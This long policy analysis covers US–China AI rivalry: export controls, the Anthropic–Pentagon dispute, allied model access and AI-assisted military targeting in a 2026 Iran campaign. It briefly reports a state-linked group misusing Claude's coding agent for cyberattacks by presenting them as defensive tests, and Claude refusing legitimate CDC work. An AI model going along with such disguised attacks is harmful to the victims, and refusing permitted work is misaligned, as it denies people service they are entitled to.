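Chinese developers are showing signs of more caution. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers, although Alibaba made its name with open-weight models. Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). EconoTimes describes a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sorts models into three tiers by how they compare with the strongest open-weight and frontier systems. In one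 tier, the developer may publish the weights under stated conditions. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek may be preparing to keep its strongest models closed. None of this amounts to a ban on releasing weights, and Beijing's policy remains unsettled.

A retreat from open weights would increase the lag between open-weight and closed models, which would hurt smaller countries and the American companies that use Chinese models. China's own lag would stay the same because its military could still get the closed models from Chinese firms, though that lag might grow a little if Chinese developers stopped learning from one another.

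### Why the gap may settle at a steady size

Followers learn a lot from the leader but have not caught up completely. The economist Li Gan offers an explanation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, a follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It has more to learn when the leader is further ahead, so copying slows down as the gap closes.

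In a simplified version, the leader gains *r* units of capability a month and the follower gains *s* units from its own research. Copying closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, it changes each month by

*r* − *s* − *dG*.

The gap stops changing when this expression equals zero, at *G* = (*r* − *s*)/*d*. Any other gap shrinks or grows towards this level. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed, *r*, gives the lag in months.

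With *r* = 1, *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, the gap settles at 6 units, or six months of the leader's progress. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes. All the values are illustrative.

| Change | Gap in capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 units | 6 months |
| Leader twice as fast (*r* = 2) | 16 units | 8 months |
| Follower's own research half as fast (*s* = 0.2) | 8 units | 8 months |
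| Copying half as effective (*d* = 0.05) | 12 units | 12 months |

When the leader doubles its speed, the capability gap grows by more than two and a half times but the lag grows by only a third. Months are therefore a poor measure of a lead when progress is accelerating. In this example, the lag stays below ten months however fast the leader moves, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. But the weapons or software flaws that only the leader can find may still multiply. Epoch's figures do not yet clearly show a growing capability gap, since the open-weight gap rose from about seven points to eight, well within the margin of error.

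The table also suggests that measures against copying could extend the lag more than measures against the follower's own research. Halving the effectiveness of copying doubles the lag, while halving the follower's own research adds two months. This assumes that the follower gets more than half of its progress from copying. If most came from its own research, slowing that research would matter more.

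In this model, a single theft would have only a temporary effect. Even if it closed the gap completely, the gap would reopen as the leader advanced, and would return to half its old size after about seven months.

If the leader stopped, the follower in the first example would need about nine months to make up its six-month lag, because it would have less and less to copy. In Gan's full model, where compute grows and better models speed up research, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the beginning. That share follows from Gan's assumptions, including the six and 12 months, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler calculation with the same 12 months, the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

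The model is consistent with the fairly steady lag since 2023, but so is the simpler explanation that both sides have improved at the same speed. The model also assumes that a follower can use whatever the leader discovers, but a follower without enough chips may know exactly how to build the next AI system and still be unable to build it.

### Why computing power matters when ideas spread

More compute gives the leader two advantages that remain even if rivals copy its models. The leader can make faster progress by running more experiments and larger training runs, and it can use its models more widely. A country with five times as many chips as a rival can run five times as many copies of the same model. The extra copies help a lot when searching millions of lines of code for flaws, because they can check more of the code, but they help much less with summarising a commander's morning reports,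 which a few copies can handle.

Followers can often match an older model with much less compute than its developer used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models' scores are too close to say with confidence which is better. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Dotterrer reports that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by less than half in the five and a half months between the two releases, so distillation or an unusually efficient design may account for much of the remaining difference.

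The savings are harder to see in the newest models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker Chinese model, cost $0.04. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute, but they suggest that a country short of chips could not run K3 nearly as widely as V4 Pro.

Research speeds up by less than the increase in compute. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, a developer with five times as much compute as a rival does research a little more than twice as fast, though it can still run five times as many copies of a model.

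The United States has far more compute than China. Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, and estimates that the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Spending is the better measure of compute, because one new AI data centre can hold more computing power than hundreds of small ones. But China has more than twice as much electricity generating capacity as the United States and is adding capacity 15 times as fast. Abundant power makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but it does not make up for a shortage of chips.

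### The state of American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since tightened some of the rules and loosened others. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is older than its current Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is still a powerful chip. According to Dotterrer, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters mainly used chips of its generation at the time.

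The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control agency, used to presume that it would refuse such sales but now considers each application on its merits. Sellers must show that the total processing power of the exported chips is no more than half that of the chips they ship to US customers, and that the exports will not go to military users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That limit is generous, because Chinese buyers who used all of it would face a twofold disadvantage in these chips, much smaller than the fivefold difference in spending. It is still unclear how many H200s have reached China under the rule, and therefore how far it has narrowed the gap.

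Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. In May the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence too, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Chinese developers could still rent computing power from other companies' data centres in third countries. A new rule, due for publication on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad will need a licence if the data centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

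The threshold allows little computing power for training a frontier model. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to train even Kimi K2.5, and K3 is almost three times as large. The threshold leaves more room for running models, particularly if a company can rent chips below the threshold at several data centres.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI developers is how much those developers relied on Nvidia chips abroad, which the controls had left accessible. These chips were decisive for building Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to reporting that Cornelißen summarises. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and now hopes for the end of the year, but insiders say the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. If Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad, the interval between its top models could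 grow from six months to 12 or more. American measures against distillation are also slowing both companies.

If Moonshot released a top model only once a year, its best model would be about six months old on average, compared with three months when it released one every six months. That alone would add three months to its average lag, though rivals such as DeepSeek might release strong models in the meantime. The predictions come from unnamed insiders, and Z.ai may find it convenient to blame American restrictions when explaining a late product to its shareholders. But the companies' earlier behaviour supports the predictions, since a developer with enough chips at home would have little reason to rent scarce ones in another country.

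Critics reply that the controls leak and that Chinese developers keep finding ways around them. DeepSeek built R1 despite a severe shortage of compute. Dotterrer calls targeted restrictions porous and politically short-lived, and the H200 decision is an example of the second problem. Elbaum argues that chip controls are insufficient because distillation greatly reduces the compute a follower needs. He wants the Pentagon to negotiate a period of exclusive access to new models before their public release, which would also delay distillation.

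Controls may also speed up the development of Chinese chips by guaranteeing customers for companies that could not compete with Nvidia in an open market. The American government used a related argument to defend the H200 sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said he expected controlled sales to strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Selling H200s keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but in the short run it also helps them train better models.

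The evidence so far suggests that controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them from following within months. The controls probably limit how widely China can use its models more than they limit its ability to build them. A developer can concentrate scarce chips on one training run, but millions of users or thousands of military agents need chips every day. The November rule is a clearer test of the controls than earlier rules were. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are released close to their original dates and match American models from six months before, the rule will have failed to slow the developers it most directly affects. A lag of a year or more on private tests would be strong evidence that the controls work, provided that Chinese developers had not slowed down for other reasons.

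## Can a government rely on the models its companies build?

A lead in frontier models belongs first to the companies that build them, and a government benefits only if it can agree on terms with them. Bowne points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) that commercial firms pay for most progress in AI and aim it at civilian customers. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its rigid contracting rules. Three years later, the Pentagon's most serious conflict with an AI developer was over which uses of a model the developer could forbid.

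### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

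In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic eventually cut its original 25 pages of restrictions to the two on surveillance and weapons, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The tension grew after American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, according to a senior official, an Anthropic executive contacted the software company Palantir to ask whether the raid had involved Claude.

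Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

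The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), but it objected to a supplier having a say. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, arguing that a military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

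The restrictions therefore had little immediate effect on operations. The two sides were arguing over who would decide on future uses, and each had a reasonable worry. A developer usually knows better than its customers where a model fails, but a model can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander might not have time to wait during an operation.

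### From the ultimatum to the courts

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

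The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company and allowed six months to switch to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines.

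Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei interpreted it as covering only the direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. He also offered the models at nominal cost during the handover. On 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

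In mid-July the Air Force wrote to several of the largest defence contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. About a month later the contractors learned that they did not have to do so immediately. ChinaTechNews reports that the Pentagon could reverse this guidance again, depending on the courts. That suggests legal uncertainty was at least partly responsible for the change, though removing the products may also have been harder than officials expected.

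Anthropic had sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations were unlawful. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into deployed copies of Claude. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. It still argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it so publicly. The court called the measures retaliation for protected speech, though it agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

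The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone would be a weak reason to exclude one company, because the models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable.

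On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation that the ruling upheld remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

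### How hard was Claude to replace?

Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Replacing it took about seven months. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He told reporters that the work in the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence software, had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to a BBC report summarised in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The department had missed its original deadline because Claude was built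 into several systems.

Seven months is about as long as the American lead over China in models. But the Pentagon did not lose that lead while it switched, because it kept using Claude during the handover and moved to other American frontier models. It could switch because the United States has several leading developers. A country with only one would have had to accept the company's terms, force it to cooperate, or use a weaker model.

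It is less clear how well the replacements worked. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he was a leading figure in the dispute and had reason to play down problems with the switch. According to an unsigned article on Circlo, some staff went back to sorting data by hand in Excel, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven that it had written with Anthropic's coding tool. Both accounts could be true, because a new model may answer questions just as well and still break software built around the old one.

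Michael himself said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever it thought of Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. Keeping two or three models ready would make the next switch faster, but it would cost more because staff have to test each model and adapt their systems to it.

The Pentagon could replace Claude in most of its work because other models were about as good, but the National Security Agency kept testing Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for finding software flaws, despite the wider ban. Agency officials argued that without it, finding and repairing flaws in military systems would be much harder, and a recently departed official compared stopping the work to "unilateral disarmament". When one company is clearly ahead, as Anthropic was in hacking, the government gains the most from its model and has the least choice of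 supplier.

Punishing Anthropic may also have made other suppliers more cautious. Bowne found that AI firms prefer contracts that both sides can negotiate, and the designation showed that a failed negotiation could cost a company far more than the contract. Circlo reports that OpenAI and other technology companies quietly lobbied the Pentagon to withdraw the designation. Companies have kept selling their models to the Pentagon since then, so any deterrent effect has been too small to cut off its supply.

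### What allies lost in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Officials were apparently worried about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

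The Commerce Department allowed release to specific trusted partners the same month, according to the title of a legal update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The wider withdrawal was temporary too, but the date when ordinary customers abroad regained access is harder to establish. Even a short interruption matters to a hospital or power company that uses a model to watch for attacks on its network, because attackers may be using other models that still work.

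Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence. A country that depends on foreign models therefore has a weakness that another government, even an ally, can expose within days. They regard this as a growing danger more than an immediate one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and countries that fix those failings have less need for the best models.

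Few countries can afford to keep training their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, such a model would cost between 8 and 43 times as much in three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running these models.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several partial protections together:

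- **Guaranteed access.** Allies would negotiate promises that the supply will continue. These might have secured a warning in June, but a promise is only as good as the government that makes it.
- **Control over inference.** A country would run models on computers under its own control. This keeps its data at home, but protects it against a cut-off only if it also holds the weights.
- **Open-weight models as a reserve.** A government would keep downloaded models to fall back on, though they will usually be weaker than the best closed ones.
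- **Regional cooperation.** Neighbouring countries would share the cost of chips and research, and would have to agree on who gets to use them.
- **Skilled people and basic security.** A country needs engineers to run any model, and well-maintained networks lose less when a model disappears.

Guaranteed access and open weights complement each other best, because they fail for different reasons. If Washington broke its promise of access, an ally could still run the open models it had already downloaded. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones, but the ally could keep using its existing copies as they became outdated.

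### Is control over access a source of power?

The June directive shows that the United States can cut other countries off from its best models almost immediately, but not that it can use this power to get what it wants from them. The directive was a response to a security concern, and it affected American customers as well. The Commerce Department was not asking allies for anything, so whether they would have made concessions is unknown.

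A threat to withdraw a model gives the leading country leverage only to the extent that the model is better than the best alternative. A free Chinese model may be nearly as good at summarising documents, so an ally that needs a model for that can ignore the threat. But the leading country's model may be so much better at finding dangerous software flaws before an enemy does that a government would make concessions to keep it.

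Using the power also gives others a reason to escape it, as Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argued in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* three months before the directive. Governments plan digital infrastructure years ahead and avoid suppliers that might suddenly change the rules. Most customers do not need the most advanced model, so they can choose a cheaper one that they expect to be able to keep using. Once they have built their systems around it, moving back to an American model becomes expensive. Muhaj and Kennedy recommend that Washington offer strong open-weight models of its own and give foreign firms a share of the work.

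At a summit in India earlier in 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told other countries that American companies could build AI infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." The opposite happened in June, so a foreign official who heard that promise now has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. Such reserves would reduce American influence somewhat even if American companies kept most of their foreign customers, because a customer with a working reserve is harder to threaten. If allied governments sign new long-term contracts for closed American models without arranging any reserve, that would be evidence that the directive did little lasting damage.

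### Does China have an easier time with its own companies?

The Chinese state has more legal power over its developers than the American government has over Anthropic. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and Beijing has long had a policy of directing civilian technology towards the armed forces. Anthropic published its objections to the American military's plans, sued the defence department and won in a lower court, which a Chinese company could hardly do in its own country. Any similar dispute in China would probably stay secret, so the absence of public ones does not prove that companies cooperate willingly.

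The Chinese military can download the country's open-weight models, as can any other military. Outsiders do not know whether the Chinese military also gets closed models before their release, whether developers train special versions for it, or how many of its units regularly use any of these models.

One incident suggests that Chinese models did not meet all the state's needs in 2025. That September, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, using Claude's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group disguised the attacks as defensive tests and used Claude for 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers may have chosen Claude because it was better than the Chinese alternatives, or because their traffic would blend in with ordinary customers' traffic. But they were relying on a model whose owner could watch them and cut them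 off. Chinese open-weight models have since improved greatly, and a group that runs one on its own machines avoids that risk.

Legal power over companies is also of limited use to an army. Beijing can order a company to hand over a model's weights, but the army still needs engineers who can fit the model into military systems. Chips are scarce, so those the army takes for daily use are unavailable to developers for training the next model.

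## What has large-scale data analysis changed in military operations?

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first large test of frontier models in combat. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). AI clearly sped up the staff work behind such strikes, but it is much less clear that AI explains the number of strikes or that the extra speed helped the United States achieve its aims in the war.

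### From a sensor to a strike

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. Suppose an Iranian missile launcher leaves its shelter. A satellite or drone photographs it, a radar may pick up its movement, and an antenna may intercept its crew's radio. All of this data can go into Palantir's Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that the system has about 179 data feeds.

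Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, then marks the launcher on the picture. People used to do this by eye. When Project Maven began in 2017, one team had five people watching drone video all day, and they still missed a lot. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. But Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times cites, put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, so somebody still has to check what it finds.

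An analyst compares the detection with other evidence, such as radio traffic from the same place. Commanders once had to consult eight or nine separate systems for this, but Maven puts everything on one map. Language models help by scanning and summarising documents, as Albergotti explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), but they do not pick the launcher out of the image.

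If the evidence holds up, staff nominate the launcher as a target. It is a dynamic target, meaning one that appears after aircraft are in the air. A headquarters or a factory is usually a deliberate target, which staff select long before the strike. Central Command keeps a list of deliberate targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list all targets of one kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance.

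Military lawyers check the target list, and reviewers re-examine each deliberate target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They have far less time when the target is a launcher that may drive away. A commander then approves or refuses the attack. Cooper promised in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

Once the commander approves, Maven proposes the unit in the best position to attack, the route and the munition, and an officer chooses among the options on a screen. After the strike, the software reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

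People therefore still decide whether to attack, but software increasingly determines which targets they look at first and how many await a decision. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become a formality. This could happen through automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

### What Maven did before Iran

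Maven's first major operational use was in support of Ukraine. In February 2022 the US European Command set up a targeting cell with staff from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The software had been built for other wars and was bad at detecting tanks in snow. The staff gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and had the algorithms retrained overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. They then passed locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes fired within seconds. For legal reasons, the Americans called these locations "points of information" rather than "targets".

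The best-known evidence on staffing comes from the same corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied its exercises with Maven in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She reported an estimate that about 20 people using the software could match the output of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The estimate may be generous, because exercises are easier than wars and it came from a unit that championed the software. Even if the true number was ten times higher, 200 people would be doing the work of 2,000.

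Needing fewer staff helps a military whether or not it leads to more strikes. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide, and its analysts can spend more time on difficult cases. But a military can also keep the same number of staff and process more targets, and the Pentagon's public statements about Iran have mostly been about speed and volume.

### Why 5,000 targets a day became 342

An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, said the targeting process handled fewer than 100 targets a day before AI. According to the official, computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000 (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026).

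American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is an average of about 342 a day, or 7% of the 5,000 a day the official gave for Maven with Claude.

The daily rate also fell during the war. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of 2,000 targets for the first four days in a court statement that C4ISRNET (2026) describes. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 after 13 days, and later editions give more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 after 38. All the totals are rounded, so the daily averages are approximate.

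| Days of the war | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 2,000 | 330 |
| 5 to 13 | 6,000 | 440 |
| 14 to 29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| 30 to 38 | 13,000 | 220 |

The gap between 5,000 and 342 does not mean that Maven failed, because processing a target is different from striking it. The official did not define "processing", which could include checking a detection and rejecting it, updating an old record, or assessing the damage after an attack. Staff may also process the same site several times. The figure of 5,000 may describe what the system can do on a busy day, whereas 342 is the daily average for American forces. In addition, staff had processed many of the deliberate targets years before the war.

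Still, the difference is so large that something other than processing probably limited the number of strikes. One possible limit is the number of aircraft available. Central Command counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about one for each target. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* gives a White House figure of more than 10,200 air sorties for the full 38 days. That figure is lower despite covering a longer period, so it must use a narrower definition. On either count, striking 5,000 targets a day would have taken at least ten times as many flights. This estimate is rough because some flights drop no bombs and ships also fired missiles.

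Munitions would run short too. Stanley's statement implies one munition per target in the opening days. At that ratio, 5,000 strikes a day would have used 190,000 munitions in 38 days.

Approval takes people's time as well. If a lawyer and an intelligence officer each spent ten minutes on a target, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take about 140 people working 12-hour shifts, while reviewing 342 would take about ten. A military that wanted the higher rate would have to find many more reviewers, give each target less attention, or let software do some of the reviewing.

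The falling rate suggests that a dwindling supply of worthwhile targets also limited American forces. They could still fly intensively when ordered to. On the last night before the ceasefire they carried out more than 800 strikes, according to Hegseth, more than twice the average number of targets for a whole day. Tired crews and worn aircraft may also have lowered the rate in the later weeks, but the published totals do not show how much each cause contributed.

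### How much of this needed a frontier model?

According to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official's figures, computer vision brought a tenfold gain and Claude brought a further fivefold gain. Computer vision is the older and narrower technology, and Maven had used it since 2017. If the figures are roughly right, Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day without a language model, which would have been enough even for the first day of the war.

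Claude may have helped by speeding up targeting, which a daily total does not measure. Of the 13,000 targets, about 4,000 were dynamic, or about 105 a day, which is close to the old processing rate of under 100. These targets required speed more than a huge increase in volume, because a launcher may be gone if staff take two hours to process it. Cooper said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and this would matter far more for those 4,000 targets than for factories that had been on a list for years.

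It is also unclear which model the military used. Stanley said that xAI's Grok had helped to deploy 2,000 munitions in the first 96 hours, which he called a testament to its efficiency. Manson's reporting, as described in an interview with Tech Policy Press, identifies the model as Claude. The military may have used both, but Stanley did not explain how anyone used Grok, and he was writing in support of a government effort to stop a lawsuit against the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. He also gave a measure of how widely the military uses language models. Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on the top-secret network every day, which he equates to as many as six million pages.

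Researchers disagree about whether people could have managed the first day without AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the tempo "unachievable by humans alone". Manson is more cautious, saying the thousand strikes need not have been because of AI. Cooper's own comparison supports Manson's caution. If the first day was nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault, the United States managed more than half as much 23 years earlier, with a much larger staff and no language models. The United States had also had decades to prepare the Iranian target list.

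A rival could probably reproduce the language model's part in Maven fairly soon. The model summarises reports and ranks a list, and one six months behind the best is likely to be good enough for both tasks. The satellites and aircraft that supply 179 data feeds, and the nine years of work that connected them to one map, would take much longer to copy. Maven is therefore better evidence for an advantage in adoption than for one in frontier models.

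### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

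An Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and that its site had once been part of the base. The change of use could be seen from above. A Washington Post analysis, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

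President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on the school. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the New York Times had reported by 11 March that a preliminary American military inquiry held the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. According to Just Security, the error lay in how the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the site. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who build target lists for failing to notice the new walls. Reviewers could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if something had looked wrong, but it is unknown whether they did. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since the school appeared even in a scan of Iranian business listings.

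In July, CNN reported that the problem went beyond a missed update. Senior commanders, rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the reason was "expediency", according to KEYT, which carried the report. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

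Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger share of the blame. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

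These accounts are less contradictory than their headlines. Analysts could have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry, and commanders under pressure could have approved it despite a warning. In that case, the software moved an existing error to the top of a list faster than people were checking the list. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that American operations commonly relied on outdated imagery, so the weakness probably predates Maven's language models.

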